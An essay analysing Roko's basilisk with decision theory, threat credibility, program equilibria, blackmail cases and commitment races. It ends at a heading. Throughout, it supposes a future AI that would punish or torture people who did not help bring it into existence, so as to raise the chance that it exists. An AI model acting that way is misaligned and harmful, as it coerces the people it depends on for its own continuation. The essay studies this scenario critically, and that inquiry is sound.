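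David Lewis (1984), in *Devil's bargains and the real world*, denied that if it is right to form an intention, it must be right to carry it out. Forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are different acts, so one can consistently approve of the first and condemn the second. Lewis thought that a person should form the intention if that is the best way to prevent an attack, but should not retaliate if the attack comes. Sadly, he added, forming the intention might cause the person to retaliate anyway.

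Derek Parfit made a similar objection in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), using an example based on Schelling's work. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber sees that threats are now useless. Taking the drug was rational. While it lasts, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, and this does nothing further to deter the robber. If an act is rational whenever it comes from a disposition that is useful to have, then burning the manuscripts is rational, which Parfit found hard to believe.

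Another of his examples had already led Gauthier to change his view. Two people live on a desert island and can read each other's intentions. One keeps threatening to set off a bomb, and the other avoids becoming a slave by acquiring a disposition to ignore threats. One day the threatener has a lapse and demands a coconut, and he will kill them both if he doesn't get it. Gauthier at first accepted that it would be rational to refuse and die. He later held that people don't have to keep to a disposition once they know acquiring it has made their lives worse.

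By 1994 Gauthier had also withdrawn his defence of retaliation. *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) compares two stories about farmers. In one, a farmer gets help with his harvest by sincerely assuring a neighbour that he will help with hers a week later. When the time comes, helping her brings him no further benefit, but he is still better off than if he had given no assurance and harvested alone, so he has reason to keep his word. In the other, a farmer threatens to let a shared lane decay if his neighbour stops helping to maintain it. If she stops anyway, carrying out the threat leaves him without a usable lane, and he would have been better off maintaining it alone and never making the threat. Gauthier concludes that it is normally irrational to carry out a threat that has failed.

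Gauthier applies the same test to Kavka's toxin puzzle, which partly resembles the basilisk because the reward depends on a forecast. A wealthy scholar who is very good at detecting insincerity will pay someone $1 million at midnight if he believes that they sincerely intend to drink a toxin the next morning. The toxin causes a day of misery, and the person will already have the money, or not, before it is time to drink. Kavka thought that drinking it couldn't be rational, but Gauthier thought that it could, because someone who forms the intention and drinks is better off than someone who never forms it.

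Gauthier did accept that carrying out some threats can be rational. A firm might have a policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts prices. Retaliation may lose money on a particular occasion, but it is still rational if the firm is better off than if it had never had the policy. The exception is what he calls an apocalyptic threat, which would bring disaster on the threatener if it failed. No benefits from the rest of the policy could make up for that, so a rational agent can't sincerely make such a threat.

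An AI could pass this test if it had gained more from the help of people who feared punishment than it would lose by punishing those who refused. But Gauthier's agents adopt a policy first and act on it later. The AI could not have adopted a policy before people chose whether to help, because it did not exist yet.

### Choosing a policy instead of an act

An AI that follows a logical decision theory can act on the best policy even if other people predicted that policy before the AI worked it out. In the toxin puzzle, such an AI drinks the toxin if the scholar's forecast depended on how the AI makes decisions.

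Suppose 100 people predict the AI's policy, and each person's choice has the payoffs in the two-step game. If the AI's policy is to leave everyone alone, nobody helps out of fear and the AI gains nothing. If its policy is to punish, some number *n* give in, and the others refuse out of stubbornness. The AI then gains 5*n* − (100 − *n*), or 6*n* − 100, so punishing is the better policy if at least 17 people give in. If 50 do, it gains 200. A causal decision theorist in the same position would not punish the 50 people who had refused, because doing so would lower its payoff by 50 and bring nothing in return.

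The objection that the AI has no causal incentive to punish is therefore correct, but it rules out punishment only by an AI that chooses actions for their causal effects. Yudkowsky made a similar point on Reddit in 2014. He called the lack of an incentive the most blatant obstacle to the basilisk, but acknowledged that most arguments for cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma are implicitly arguments against this objection.

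Supporters of logical decision theories often argue that agents who follow these theories do better. Lewis and Parfit could answer that the best policy may require irrational acts. Parfit replied to a similar argument from Gauthier that people can benefit from believing a false theory of rationality. This answer might settle what to call the AI's behaviour, but it wouldn't make the AI any less dangerous, because a machine that reliably follows its best policy will punish people whether or not punishing them is rational.

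The calculation assumes that punishing causes the 50 people to give in. It also treats their responses as fixed, although they might have their own policies about giving in to threats.

### The bluffing objection

Yudkowsky's other objection in 2014 was that a blackmailer most wants the target to believe the threat and would rather not spend anything on carrying it out. This objection applies even to an AI that chooses policies. He compared the situation to defecting in the prisoner's dilemma against a player who trusts that the cooperation is mutual. The AI would defect by letting people believe in the punishment and never punishing anyone.

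If 50 of the 100 people give in regardless of the AI's real policy, punishing the others is worth 200 to the AI and bluffing is worth 250. The difference of 50 is what the AI loses by carrying out the punishments.

A defender can reply that people would also predict a policy of bluffing. They would then have nothing to fear and wouldn't help, so the AI would have to carry out its threats. With these numbers, the reply succeeds if fewer than 40 people would give in to a bluff, because 40 would be worth 200, the same as the policy of punishing.

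The defender can strengthen the reply by reducing how much the AI expects to lose by punishing, as the 2026 post does by having the AI punish people in only a small share of worlds. In the two-step game, a target gives in whenever the penalty multiplied by its probability is more than 3. Suppose the AI can inflict a penalty of 10,000 and still lose only 1 each time it punishes. It then needs to punish only slightly more than 3 refusals in 10,000, so its expected loss for 50 refusals is about 0.015. If bluffing would lose it even one person's help, which is worth 5, it does better to punish.

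Punishing rarely wouldn't help Roko's benevolent AI much. It would count the victims' suffering as a loss, and the threat works only if the expected suffering for each refusal stays above 3, however rarely the AI punishes. The reply works better for an AI that doesn't care about people.

Even then, the reply works only if what people expect depends on what the AI will really do. If exactly the same people would give in to a bluff, any resources the AI spends on punishing are wasted. The condition holds for Alice, who can read Bob's program and see whether it contains a real punishment or a bluff. It also holds in Kavka's example, where the nation's enemy has spies, but Kavka regards such cases as unusual and says that bluffing will generally be promising. Schelling points out that it is easier to convince someone of something true than of something false, because the truth can be backed by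 evidence such as a doctor's report or audited accounts. A future AI that really meant to punish people could not send them such evidence.

If a person can follow the AI's reasoning, as the 2026 post supposes, they can also see that bluffing would take fewer resources than punishing, so they have reason to expect a bluff. A defender of the argument may answer that the AI would foresee this and punish. But foreseeing it gives the AI a reason to punish only if people would have expected something different had it decided to bluff. Someone who knows nothing about the AI except the argument they read on a forum will expect the same thing whether the AI decides to punish or to bluff.

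## Influencing people who act before the AI exists

A later agent can influence an earlier one only if the earlier agent's expectations depend on what the later agent decides. Alice's expectations about Bob do, because she can read his entire program before anyone switches him on, but a forum reader's expectations about the AI don't.

### Alice reads Bob's program

Engineers have written Bob's program and will start it next year. Alice has a copy now and is deciding whether to leave Bob some money. She finds that the program will check whether she left the money and harm her if she didn't, even though harming her uses resources and brings in no money. As in the two-step game, Alice loses 3 by giving in and 10 if Bob punishes her, so she leaves the money. If the program did nothing after a refusal, she would have found that out and kept the money.

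The program determines both what Bob will do next year and what Alice expects when she reads it this year. Her choice therefore depends on his decision, even though his decision comes later and can't cause it. This dependence without causation is acausal influence. It doesn't change the past, so if Alice refuses to pay, Bob can't later turn her refusal into a payment.

Alice has to know the program, and Bob has to take account of her knowledge. A causal decision theorist won't punish her for refusing to pay. Neither will an evidential decision theorist who already knows that she refused, because punishing her can't be evidence of a payment he knows he didn't get. Bob has to follow the policy that is best overall, as updateless decision theory recommends. He also has to know that Alice read the program. If he thinks she didn't, he has nothing to gain by punishing her, even if she did.

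If the engineers explicitly instructed Bob to follow the policy, it would be an ordinary threat, like Kavka's retaliation machine, so the basilisk argument requires Bob to work out the policy himself. Alice then has to follow his reasoning to its conclusion, which might take her far longer than it takes him if he is much more intelligent.

### Programs that read each other

Game theorists have proved that agents in roughly this position can make conditional deals. In a program game, each player submits a program that receives the text of the other player's program and then chooses an action for the player who submitted it. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

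A simple example is CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, two players who both submit CliqueBot get $10 each. If one player switches to any other program, CliqueBot defects and that player gets at most $1, so neither has a reason to switch. However, *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) points out that this cooperation is fragile, because two slightly different versions of CliqueBot will defect against each other.

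In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) analyse a more robust program called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches for a proof, up to a set length, that the other program will cooperate. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. Two copies can cooperate with each other, even though neither will do so until it has proved that the other will. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Roughly, if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement. Two DupocBots meet this condition, because a short enough proof that they cooperate would make them cooperate. If the permitted length is large enough, both programs find such a proof.

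Alice could use the same method against threats by giving in only after proving that Bob would punish a refusal. If her proof system proves only true statements, Bob would get her money only if he really would punish a refusal, which is what a defender of the basilisk needs.

Programs can also simulate each other. Cooper and colleagues describe a program that cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise runs the other program and copies its action. This small chance of cooperating outright keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever. The method works even when the other program is a large neural network, about which it may be impossible to prove anything useful, but the simulating program must have a copy of the network and be able to run it.

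In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz proved that an outcome can occur in a program equilibrium if it is achievable in the original game and gives each player at least as much as they could secure if the other player were trying to hurt them. In the two-step threat, the target can always limit its loss to 3 by giving in, and the threatener can always get at least 0 by never punishing. The theorem therefore allows both a successful threat, which leaves the target with −3 and the threatener with 5, and an unpunished refusal, which leaves both with 0. It doesn't determine which to expect. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) treats having so many equilibria as a drawback of full transparency, since some are much worse for the players than those of the original game.

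In the earlier analysis, the threat was empty because the threatener made a new decision after the refusal. A program game removes that decision, since each player has already submitted a program. It also makes several other assumptions. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) requires every program either to finish or to have a default action, such as defecting, that counts as its answer. It also lets programs read their own text, although they can do without this if they contain instructions for reproducing themselves. The main assumptions suit Alice and Bob much better than a forum reader and a future AI:

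| Assumption | Alice and Bob | A forum reader and a future AI |
|---|---|---|
| Each side can read the other's program | Alice has Bob's program, and Bob knows she has read it | Nobody has written the AI's program |
| The program they read is the one that will run | The engineers will start the same program | The reader has no program to compare |
| The analysis reaches an answer | Alice can follow Bob's reasoning to the end | The reader can only guess where the AI's reasoning leads |
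| Both sides know the possible actions and payoffs | Alice can see what Bob wants | The reader has to guess what the AI wants |

### Taking the source code away

The proofs show that these conditions are enough for a deal, but weaker ones would often be enough too. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* replaces the source code with a single number that measures how much the two players' policies differ. With a suitable measure, this number can support the same cooperative outcomes as full access to the code.

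In one example, two players each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player submits a threshold. Both players then see the difference between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, and each cooperates if the number they see is no higher than their own threshold. If both thresholds are 1, both players always cooperate. Suppose one player lowers their threshold to 0.9. That player now defects 20% of the time, which gains them 0.2 on average. But the other player also sees a larger difference and defects 10% of the time, which loses the first player 0.3 on average. The first player ends up 0.1 worse off, so seeing a noisy measure of the difference is enough to deter this kind of cheating.

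Duclaux and colleagues reach a similar result in simulations with eight simple programs. They define transparency as the share of a program's uncertainty about its opponent's identity that a signal removes. If programs need to be only 50% confident that they are facing an opponent they would cooperate with, full cooperation becomes stable at a transparency of 14% for one kind of signal and 7% for another. If they need to be certain, transparency must be complete. The simulations cover only cooperation between these programs, so the percentages don't carry over to threats against people, but they suggest that a defender need not give up just because nobody has the AI's source code.

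In all these cases, however, the signal depends on the program it describes. If the number in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* is the same whatever the players submit, the only equilibria are those of the original game. Duclaux and colleagues prove a more general result about players with undetectable deviations, meaning players who can always switch to a program that acts differently without changing what the opponent observes. In any equilibrium without randomisation, such a player must be doing what is best given the opponent's action, just as in the original game. Tests don't necessarily solve this problem. If Alice could only test Bob on practice cases, and Bob could recognise them, he could behave one way in practice and another when it mattered.

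A future AI can depart from what a forum reader expects without the reader being able to detect it. The wording of Roko's post is the same whether the AI punishes people or leaves them alone. If some readers refuse to help, the AI does best to leave them alone, because punishing them wouldn't change what anyone had read. The reader is like the predictor who relies on a birthmark, and a logical decision theorist takes both boxes against that predictor.

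The April 2026 post *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* uses "compelling" partly to mean that knowing an argument can predictably affect what people do. The basilisk may well be compelling in this sense, but then the argument itself influences people, and it would do so just as much if no AI ever punished anyone.

### When punishing would pay

A comment on *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, a post by the LessWrong moderator Raemon, raises a fair objection by asking why the AI couldn't reason that torture makes people slightly more likely to cooperate. If their cooperation makes the AI more likely to exist, even a slight increase might be worth the resources spent on torture.

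A simple inequality, which doesn't come from the literature on the basilisk, illustrates when this would be true. Let *q*₁ be the probability that a person helps if the AI's real policy is to punish those who don't, and *q*₀ the probability if its real policy is to leave them alone. Let *g* be what the AI gains from one person's help and *c* what it loses each time it punishes someone.

A policy of punishing is worth *q*₁*g* − (1 − *q*₁)*c* per person, and a policy of not punishing is worth *q*₀*g*. Punishing is therefore the better policy only if

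(*q*₁ − *q*₀)*g* > (1 − *q*₁)*c*.

The left side is the extra help the policy brings, and the right side is what the AI expects to lose by carrying it out. With *g* = 5 and *c* = 1, this gives the same results as the earlier example of 100 people.

If people's beliefs come from a forum post and don't depend on the AI's real policy, *q*₁ equals *q*₀ and the left side is zero. As long as some people refuse and punishing them uses any resources, the right side is positive, so punishing leaves the AI worse off. A larger *g* or a larger number of believers doesn't change this, because people would be just as frightened, and help just as much, if the AI punished no one.

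The picture changes if there is even a weak dependence. The table shows how large *q*₁ must be when nobody would help without the threat, so that *q*₀ is zero:

| Gain from one person's help (*g*) | Loss from each punishment (*c*) | Punishing pays if *q*₁ is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.000001 |

When *g* is 1,000 and *c* is 1, the policy has to win over only about one person in a thousand. The AI gains 1,000 from that person and loses 999 by punishing the rest. So even if people's beliefs depend only slightly on what the AI would do, that may be enough for the basilisk to work. To refute it, a sceptic has to argue that there is no dependence, or that it works against the AI.

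Punishment could easily work against the AI, since people may react to the threat as Roko did and oppose building it. Suppose that 20 people in a group of 1,000 would help if the AI left everyone alone, and that a real policy of punishment would lead five of them to stop helping. With *g* = 1,000 and *c* = 1, the AI would lose 5,000 in help and another 985 by punishing everyone who didn't help. It would lose more still if the five began to campaign against it. If people reacted as Roko did, punishment would make the AI less likely to exist even if they could read its intentions perfectly.

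### What a benevolent AI would gain

If 150,000 people die preventable deaths each day, Roko's AI would save about 104 lives by arriving one minute earlier. Suppose, generously, that each additional committed donor would bring the AI forward by a minute. Suppose also that nobody would donate without the threat. If the AI considered each punishment as bad as ten deaths, it would have to persuade about 9% of potential donors for punishing the rest to do more good than harm. If it considered each punishment as bad as 100 deaths, the figure would be about half.

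These figures make the policy look better than it is because they leave out the harm to donors who give in. Someone who gives away all their disposable income out of fear is worse off too, and a benevolent AI would count this against the plan. It would also have to consider the distress of people who learn of the threat and can do nothing to help. Yudkowsky later wrote that he had thought it obvious that an AI based on coherent extrapolated volition would never do what Roko described.

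A benevolent AI could also promise to reward donors instead of threatening punishment. If people can predict its policy well enough for a threat to work, they can also predict a policy of rewarding donors. The reward would use resources, but the AI would value the donor's happiness in itself and would regret a victim's suffering. Someone defending the punishment argument might answer that fear motivates people more than hope does, or that a good future would leave little to offer as a reward. Either could be true, but they would have to show that threats work better than promises by enough to outweigh the harm of the torture.

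### What an indifferent AI would gain

An AI that doesn't care about people loses only the resources it uses to punish them, and to a sufficiently powerful AI these might be trivial. Suppose that one person's help raises the AI's probability of existing by one in a trillion, and that punishing one person takes 1 part in 10³⁰ of its eventual resources. Punishing people would then benefit the AI if it raised the probability that each person helps by more than 1 in 10¹⁸. These numbers are invented, but they show why a sceptic can't rely on the waste of resources to argue that an indifferent AI wouldn't punish people.

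The gain is more doubtful. An AI that can punish anyone already knows that it exists, so it gains nothing from a greater chance of existing unless it judges its policy across all possible worlds, including those where nobody builds it. The help also has to favour this AI in particular. Someone who funds AI research in general makes many possible AIs more likely, and if one of the others takes control first, this AI gets nothing. Rival AIs might also make opposite demands. For most people's help, *g* could be close to zero or negative, even if a few engineers could make a large difference.

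The indifferent AI is therefore the more serious threat on one side of the inequality, but on the other side, its policy is harder to predict. Roko had a reason to think he knew his AI's goals, since its designers were supposed to give it humanity's values. Someone who fears an AI with almost any goal has much less to go on.

### How detailed the prediction must be

Yudkowsky has relied on this lack of knowledge since his angry reply to Roko in 2010. He wrote then that only people who thought about such an AI in enough detail could give it a motive to blackmail them, and that he wasn't sure he knew enough detail himself. By 2014 he was more definite, writing that "literally nobody on Earth, including me" had the knowledge to become a target of this kind of blackmail, even by trying.

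Raemon agrees, arguing that making a specific conditional deal with an AI requires a high-resolution simulation of it, which might take a brain the size of a planet: "A human vaguely imagining a hypothetical future AI does not count." But Raemon also quotes Andrew Critch, who expects distant agents to reach agreements mainly through short arguments or proofs about each other, because simulations take a lot of computation and nested ones may never end. One of the results Critch recommends takes only six lines of logic. If he is right, the size of the human brain isn't the main obstacle, because a person could follow a short proof about an AI. But the proof would need premises about how that AI makes decisions, and nobody can get those from a program that doesn't exist.

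In 2026 a LessWrong user asked for one clear reason not to worry about acausal extortion. One reply said that a human can't model a superintelligence well enough to tell whether it must really punish people or only needs to pretend. The user answered, "I might not need high fidelity." Nobody can predict the exact moves of Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, but anyone who knows the rules can predict that it will usually give up a pawn rather than a queen. In the same way, the user argued, people can expect a superintelligence to want to exist without knowing much else about it.

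This is a good reason to think that rough predictions about an AI can be accurate, but an accurate prediction need not depend on what that particular AI does. Someone who knew only the rules of chess would predict that Stockfish doesn't give away its queen whenever it can. Predictions like this are usually right because strong chess programs have a lot in common. The person would predict the same thing even if Stockfish's programmers had made it give its queen away, so in the inequality, *q*₁ would still equal *q*₀.

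A defender can reply that the reader is working through a rough version of the AI's own reasoning, not just applying a general rule. If correct reasoning about threats leads to leaving people alone, careful readers are at least slightly more likely to reach that conclusion than they would be if correct reasoning led to punishment. The AI's decision and the reader's forecast would then be loosely connected, like two students' answers to the same sum, even if one student is much better at arithmetic.

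This is hard to rule out because logical decision theories are not precise enough. They deal fairly clearly with exact copies, but there is no agreed account of how similar two pieces of reasoning must be before an agent should treat them as the same procedure. However, the record of human reasoning about the basilisk doesn't suggest a close connection. Roko and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether timeless decision theory leads to punishment, and Roko's post could frighten readers whichever of them was right.

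The user also recalled Yudkowsky suggesting that it would be rational to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma with an AI from another universe that wanted only to make paperclips, though by the user's account he said only "I didn't say you should defect." No human could model such an AI in detail, so a lack of detail might not prevent blackmail either. But the prisoner's dilemma is an easier case. Both players face the same choice, so if they reason alike they may choose alike, even if neither can predict the other in detail. In the basilisk, the AI decides whether to punish and the person decides whether to help. Reasoning alike doesn't connect these two decisions unless the person also forms an expectation about the AI that depends on what it would really do.

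The same reply to the user reported that someone had asked Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute whether a superintelligence could really drive the relevant probability below about 1 in 10²⁴. Soares answered, "Flatly: yes." The person who reported this explained that the AI would know that humans could not know what it would do.

Soares's answer is more reasonable than it sounds. If a belief came entirely from forum posts and their retellings, a superintelligence with good records could trace it to them and be extremely confident that its own policy played no part. But those records wouldn't show the loose connection between human and AI reasoning. Until somebody works out how a logical decision theory should treat that connection, nobody can justify a figure as small as 1 in 10²⁴, and the defender can't show that the connection is strong enough either. When punishment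 uses almost no resources, the direction of its effect matters more than the size, and that direction could be negative, because someone who reasoned well enough to foresee a punishing AI might, like Roko, decide to oppose it.

These doubts apply to humans trying to predict an AI. One commenter on Raemon's post agreed that acausal extortion between humans and AIs probably doesn't work, but worried about what would happen once advanced AIs existed. Such AIs might be able to read or simulate each other's programs, which would put them much closer to Alice's position than any human is.

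## Refusing to give in to threats

Alice pays Bob because she reads in his program that he will punish a refusal. But if Bob worked out this policy himself, he considered how she would respond. If he had known that she would refuse whatever he did, his best policy would have been to leave her alone, because punishing her would have lowered his payoff by 1 and gained him nothing. Some supporters of logical decision theories conclude that a rational target always refuses, and that nobody who understands this will make threats.

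In his 2010 reply to Roko, Yudkowsky called it an "obvious equilibrium" for agents to make every acausal trade that benefits both sides and ignore all acausal blackmail, though he accepted that nobody could prove this yet. According to the Alignment Forum's entry on the basilisk, nobody has formally defined an equilibrium free of blackmail, but nobody has proved that an agent following a logical decision theory would give in, either. Tennenholtz's theorem about programs that read each other doesn't settle the question, because it allows both a successful threat and an unpunished refusal.

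### Mechanical blackmail

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) describe a case in which refusing is the better policy. A blackmailer has information that would incriminate both her and her target. She has written a program that will publish the information unless the target sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. She can't stop the program once it is running, and publication would cost each of them $1 million. She therefore starts it only if she predicts that the target will pay, and her predictions are always right. The target receives a letter saying that the program is running.

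An agent who follows causal or evidential decision theory pays the $1,000, because refusing would lose $1 million. The blackmailer foresees this and starts the program. Either agent would have liked to bind itself to refusing beforehand. A functional decision theorist doesn't need to, because it compares what happens under each policy. If its policy is to pay, it gets the letter and loses $1,000, but if its policy is to refuse, the blackmailer foresees this and never sends the letter. The agent therefore refuses, and would do so even if the letter came.

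Now suppose the blackmailer sometimes wrongly predicts that a person who would refuse will pay. That person loses $1 million whenever this happens.

| Chance that she wrongly predicts payment | Expected loss from refusing | Loss from paying | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $1,000 | Refuse |
| 0.09% | $900 | $1,000 | Refuse |
| 0.11% | $1,100 | $1,000 | Pay |

The two policies are equally good at an error rate of 0.1%. Yudkowsky and Soares say the agent would pay at a rate of 0.011%, but the expected loss from refusing would then be only $110, so this is probably a misprint for 0.11%.

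The greater the threatened harm, the more accurately the blackmailer has to identify refusers for refusing to be worthwhile. If publication would cost the target $1 billion, refusing would be the better policy only if the blackmailer wrongly targeted fewer than one refuser in a million. This is a problem for refusal as an answer to the basilisk, which threatens enormous harm.

The result also depends on the blackmailer targeting only people she expects to pay. If she started the program against everyone, the functional decision theorist would pay too, because refusing would lose $1 million and wouldn't prevent the letter. The example shows that refusing is the best policy against a blackmailer who avoids people who refuse, but it doesn't show whether real threateners would avoid them.

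### Evidential blackmail

Evidential decision theorists have another weakness, which *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) illustrates with an AI that trades shares. The AI has invested in a company whose chief executive might be involved in a scandal. It thinks the probability of a scandal is 0.4%, and one would cost the AI $150 million. A researcher known for honesty finds out whether there is a scandal. The researcher has also read the AI's source code and can predict perfectly how it will respond to a request for $100 million.

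The researcher sends the request only if there is no scandal and the AI will pay, or if there is a scandal and the AI will refuse. The message explains this rule. An AI that follows evidential decision theory reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, and if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. It pays because paying is evidence of the smaller loss.

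But paying has no effect on whether there is a scandal, so a causal decision theorist refuses. An AI that would pay receives the message whenever there is no scandal, so its expected loss before any message arrives is 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150, or $100.2 million. The expected loss for an AI that would refuse is 0.004 × 150, or $0.6 million. Yudkowsky and Soares show that a functional decision theorist also refuses in a similar case, where the bad news is about termites.

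| Decision theory | Mechanical blackmail | Evidential blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Pays | Refuses |
| Evidential | Pays | Pays |
| Functional | Refuses | Refuses |

The researcher never threatens to harm the AI, so an evidential decision theorist could resolve to refuse every threat and still lose money to someone who only delivers news. A person might make the same mistake about the basilisk by helping it because helping would be a reassuring sign about their own fate, even if helping had no influence on what the basilisk would do.

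### What the theory leaves open

To compare the two policies, a functional decision theorist has to imagine their decision procedure giving an answer it doesn't give. This is like imagining that 6,288 + 1,048 is something other than 7,336. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge they have no satisfactory account of how to do this. They also claim that their theory does at least as well as its rivals in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on what the agent does, but they can't yet define fairness formally.

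In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz considers the missing account a serious problem. Mathematicians often suppose something false to derive a contradiction, and in ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction. If functional decision theorists reasoned this way, they could conclude both that the blackmailer would send the letter if they refused and that she wouldn't.

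In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about whether two systems are running the same procedure. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one doesn't. The calculator is doing ordinary arithmetic if the foreigners use the sign to mark positive numbers, but it is computing the negative of each answer if they use the sign as other people do. Nothing inside the calculator determines which description is correct. The same doubt could arise about whether an AI's model of a person runs that person's decision procedure.

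### The case for paying

Schwarz also thinks the theory gives the wrong advice about blackmail. He imagines someone who can escape ruin by making a single payment of $1 to a blackmailer. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting people but not infallible, and the victim will never be in a similar situation again. Schwarz thinks the victim should obviously pay. The victim has already received the demand, and refusing now can't change that, even if people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. He concedes that neither side can prove its view from premises the other accepts.

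In another of his cases, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, his father would probably not have had him, so the theory recommends that he have them. He would then make himself miserable to secure an existence he already has. The AI in the basilisk would likewise use resources to make its existence more likely when it already exists.

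MacAskill's best-known example has two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn to death anyone who takes the box, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor put the bomb there because she predicted that the person choosing would take the right box. If she had predicted the opposite, she would have put no bomb in the left box. She makes only one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. Functional decision theory recommends taking the left box, even to someone who can see the bomb. MacAskill objects that people who know exactly what each act will bring should choose the act with the best outcome.

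Abram Demski, a researcher sympathetic to logical decision theories, replied that one should judge the policy by the probabilities that define the problem. Evaluated before the prediction, a policy of taking the left box saves $100 and leads to death about once in a trillion trillion cases. Demski holds that anyone who poses a decision problem should say how agents come to be in it. This is hard to do for the basilisk. To show that refusing is the best policy, someone would have to say how likely the AI is to punish people who refuse and how that likelihood depends on their willingness to refuse, and the basilisk argument includes neither.

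MacAskill prefers to assess acts and dispositions separately, so it can be right to become a person who refuses blackmail but wrong to refuse when blackmailed. Lewis said much the same about forming an intention to retaliate and then retaliating. A threatener only needs to know whether the target will refuse, so this dispute matters less to them than to philosophers. Schwarz points out that a causal decision theorist proud enough to prefer ruin to submission would also refuse, which would give blackmailers the same reason not to threaten them.

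### Commitment races

Refusal deters threateners who adjust their plans to suit the target. But a threatener can try to make the target do the adjusting. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each decides whether to swerve. Here are one driver's payoffs, which are the same for the other driver:

| | Other driver swerves | Other driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 0 | −1 |
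| Go straight | 5 | −100 |

If the other driver swerves with probability *s*, going straight is worth 5*s* − 100(1 − *s*) and swerving is worth −(1 − *s*). Going straight is better when *s* is above 99/104, or about 95%. If one driver visibly locks the steering wheel, the other does better by swerving, so each wants to lock theirs first. If both lock their wheels before noticing the other has, they crash and lose 100 each. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, called this kind of problem a commitment race.

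Updateless decision theory may not remove the need to race to commit first. An agent who follows it can act on the policy it would have wanted to commit to, even after seeing the other driver's locked wheel, but the other driver may reason in the same way. Anthony DiGiovanni argues in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) that updatelessness leaves both agents with an incentive to limit how much their choices depend on each other's. If both ignore what the other has committed to, they are in effect choosing at the same moment, and they will crash if each is more than 95% confident that the other will swerve.

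The same symmetry holds between a target and a threatener. To avoid being exploited, the target refuses no matter what the threatener has committed to. DiGiovanni asks why the target should then expect the threatener to adapt to the target's policy. The threatener may have concluded that most people give in to unconditional demands, and committed to punishing refusals without looking at any particular target.

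The problem would disappear if all sufficiently capable agents reasoned in the same way about threats and knew it, but DiGiovanni doubts that they would. Agents with the same decision theory can still start with different beliefs about whom they are likely to meet, and can learn different lessons from different histories of bargaining. He expects intelligent agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, but doesn't think that these arguments establish it. He also notes that a causal decision theorist can commit in advance to resisting exploitation, so people don't need a logical decision theory to refuse to give in.

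In the basilisk scenario, people act before the AI exists, which in a sense gives them the advantage of moving first. An AI that follows causal decision theory would have to take their choices as given. An updateless AI chooses the policy that looks best without taking those choices as given, so it wouldn't treat their acting first as a reason to spare them.

### Giving in some of the time

A target who always refuses may suffer badly if the threatener is stubborn or has made an honest mistake about what is fair. Yudkowsky has suggested a compromise for the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other either accepts or rejects the proposal, leaving both with nothing if they reject it. Suppose that $5 each is fair and the first player demands $6. Under his compromise, the second player accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The first player's expected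 gain is then slightly below $6 × 5/6 = $5, which is less than they would get by making a fair offer.

| First player's demand | Chance of acceptance just below | First player expects just below | Second player expects about |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 5/6 | $5 | $3.33 |
| $8 | 5/8 | $5 | $1.25 |
| $9 | 5/9 | $5 | $0.56 |

This policy of sometimes accepting unfair offers does better than always rejecting them against someone who makes them anyway, because always rejecting them leaves the second player with nothing. It also works against a first player who has committed to demanding $9 and can't back down, since that player still gets less on average than by making a fair offer.

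The method also works for the game of Chicken above. If the drivers tossed a coin to decide who swerves, each would expect (5 − 1) ÷ 2, or 2. Suppose instead that the first driver commits to going straight, and the second swerves 97% of the time. The first driver then expects 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100, or 1.85, which is less than 2. The second driver loses 3.97 on average, compared with 100 by never swerving and 1 by always swerving. By accepting an extra loss of almost 3, the second driver makes committing worse for the first driver than the coin toss, but the extra loss is wasted if the first driver would have committed regardless.

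In the two-step threat, the threatener gains 5 if the target gives in, loses 1 by punishing a refusal, and gets 0 by making no threat. If the target gives in with probability *p*, the threat's expected value is 5*p* − (1 − *p*), or 6*p* − 1. The target can therefore give in almost one time in six without making the threat worthwhile. The threshold is the same in the example of 100 people, where the AI needed at least 17 to give in.

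If the threatener gains 1,000 from compliance and still loses only 1 by punishing, the threat is unprofitable only if the target gives in less than once in 1,001 times. Partial refusal is then almost the same as complete refusal. A target who doesn't know what the threatener stands to gain or lose, as with an AI that nobody has built, can't work out a safe probability of giving in, and the usual advice in that case is simply to refuse.

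DiGiovanni objects that policies like these work only if the other side responds to them or has adopted the same policy. The expected loss won't deter a threatener who has already decided to ignore the target's policy. The threatener may lose by threatening this target, but the target suffers as well, and the threatener can still gain overall if enough other targets always give in.

### Norms against extortion

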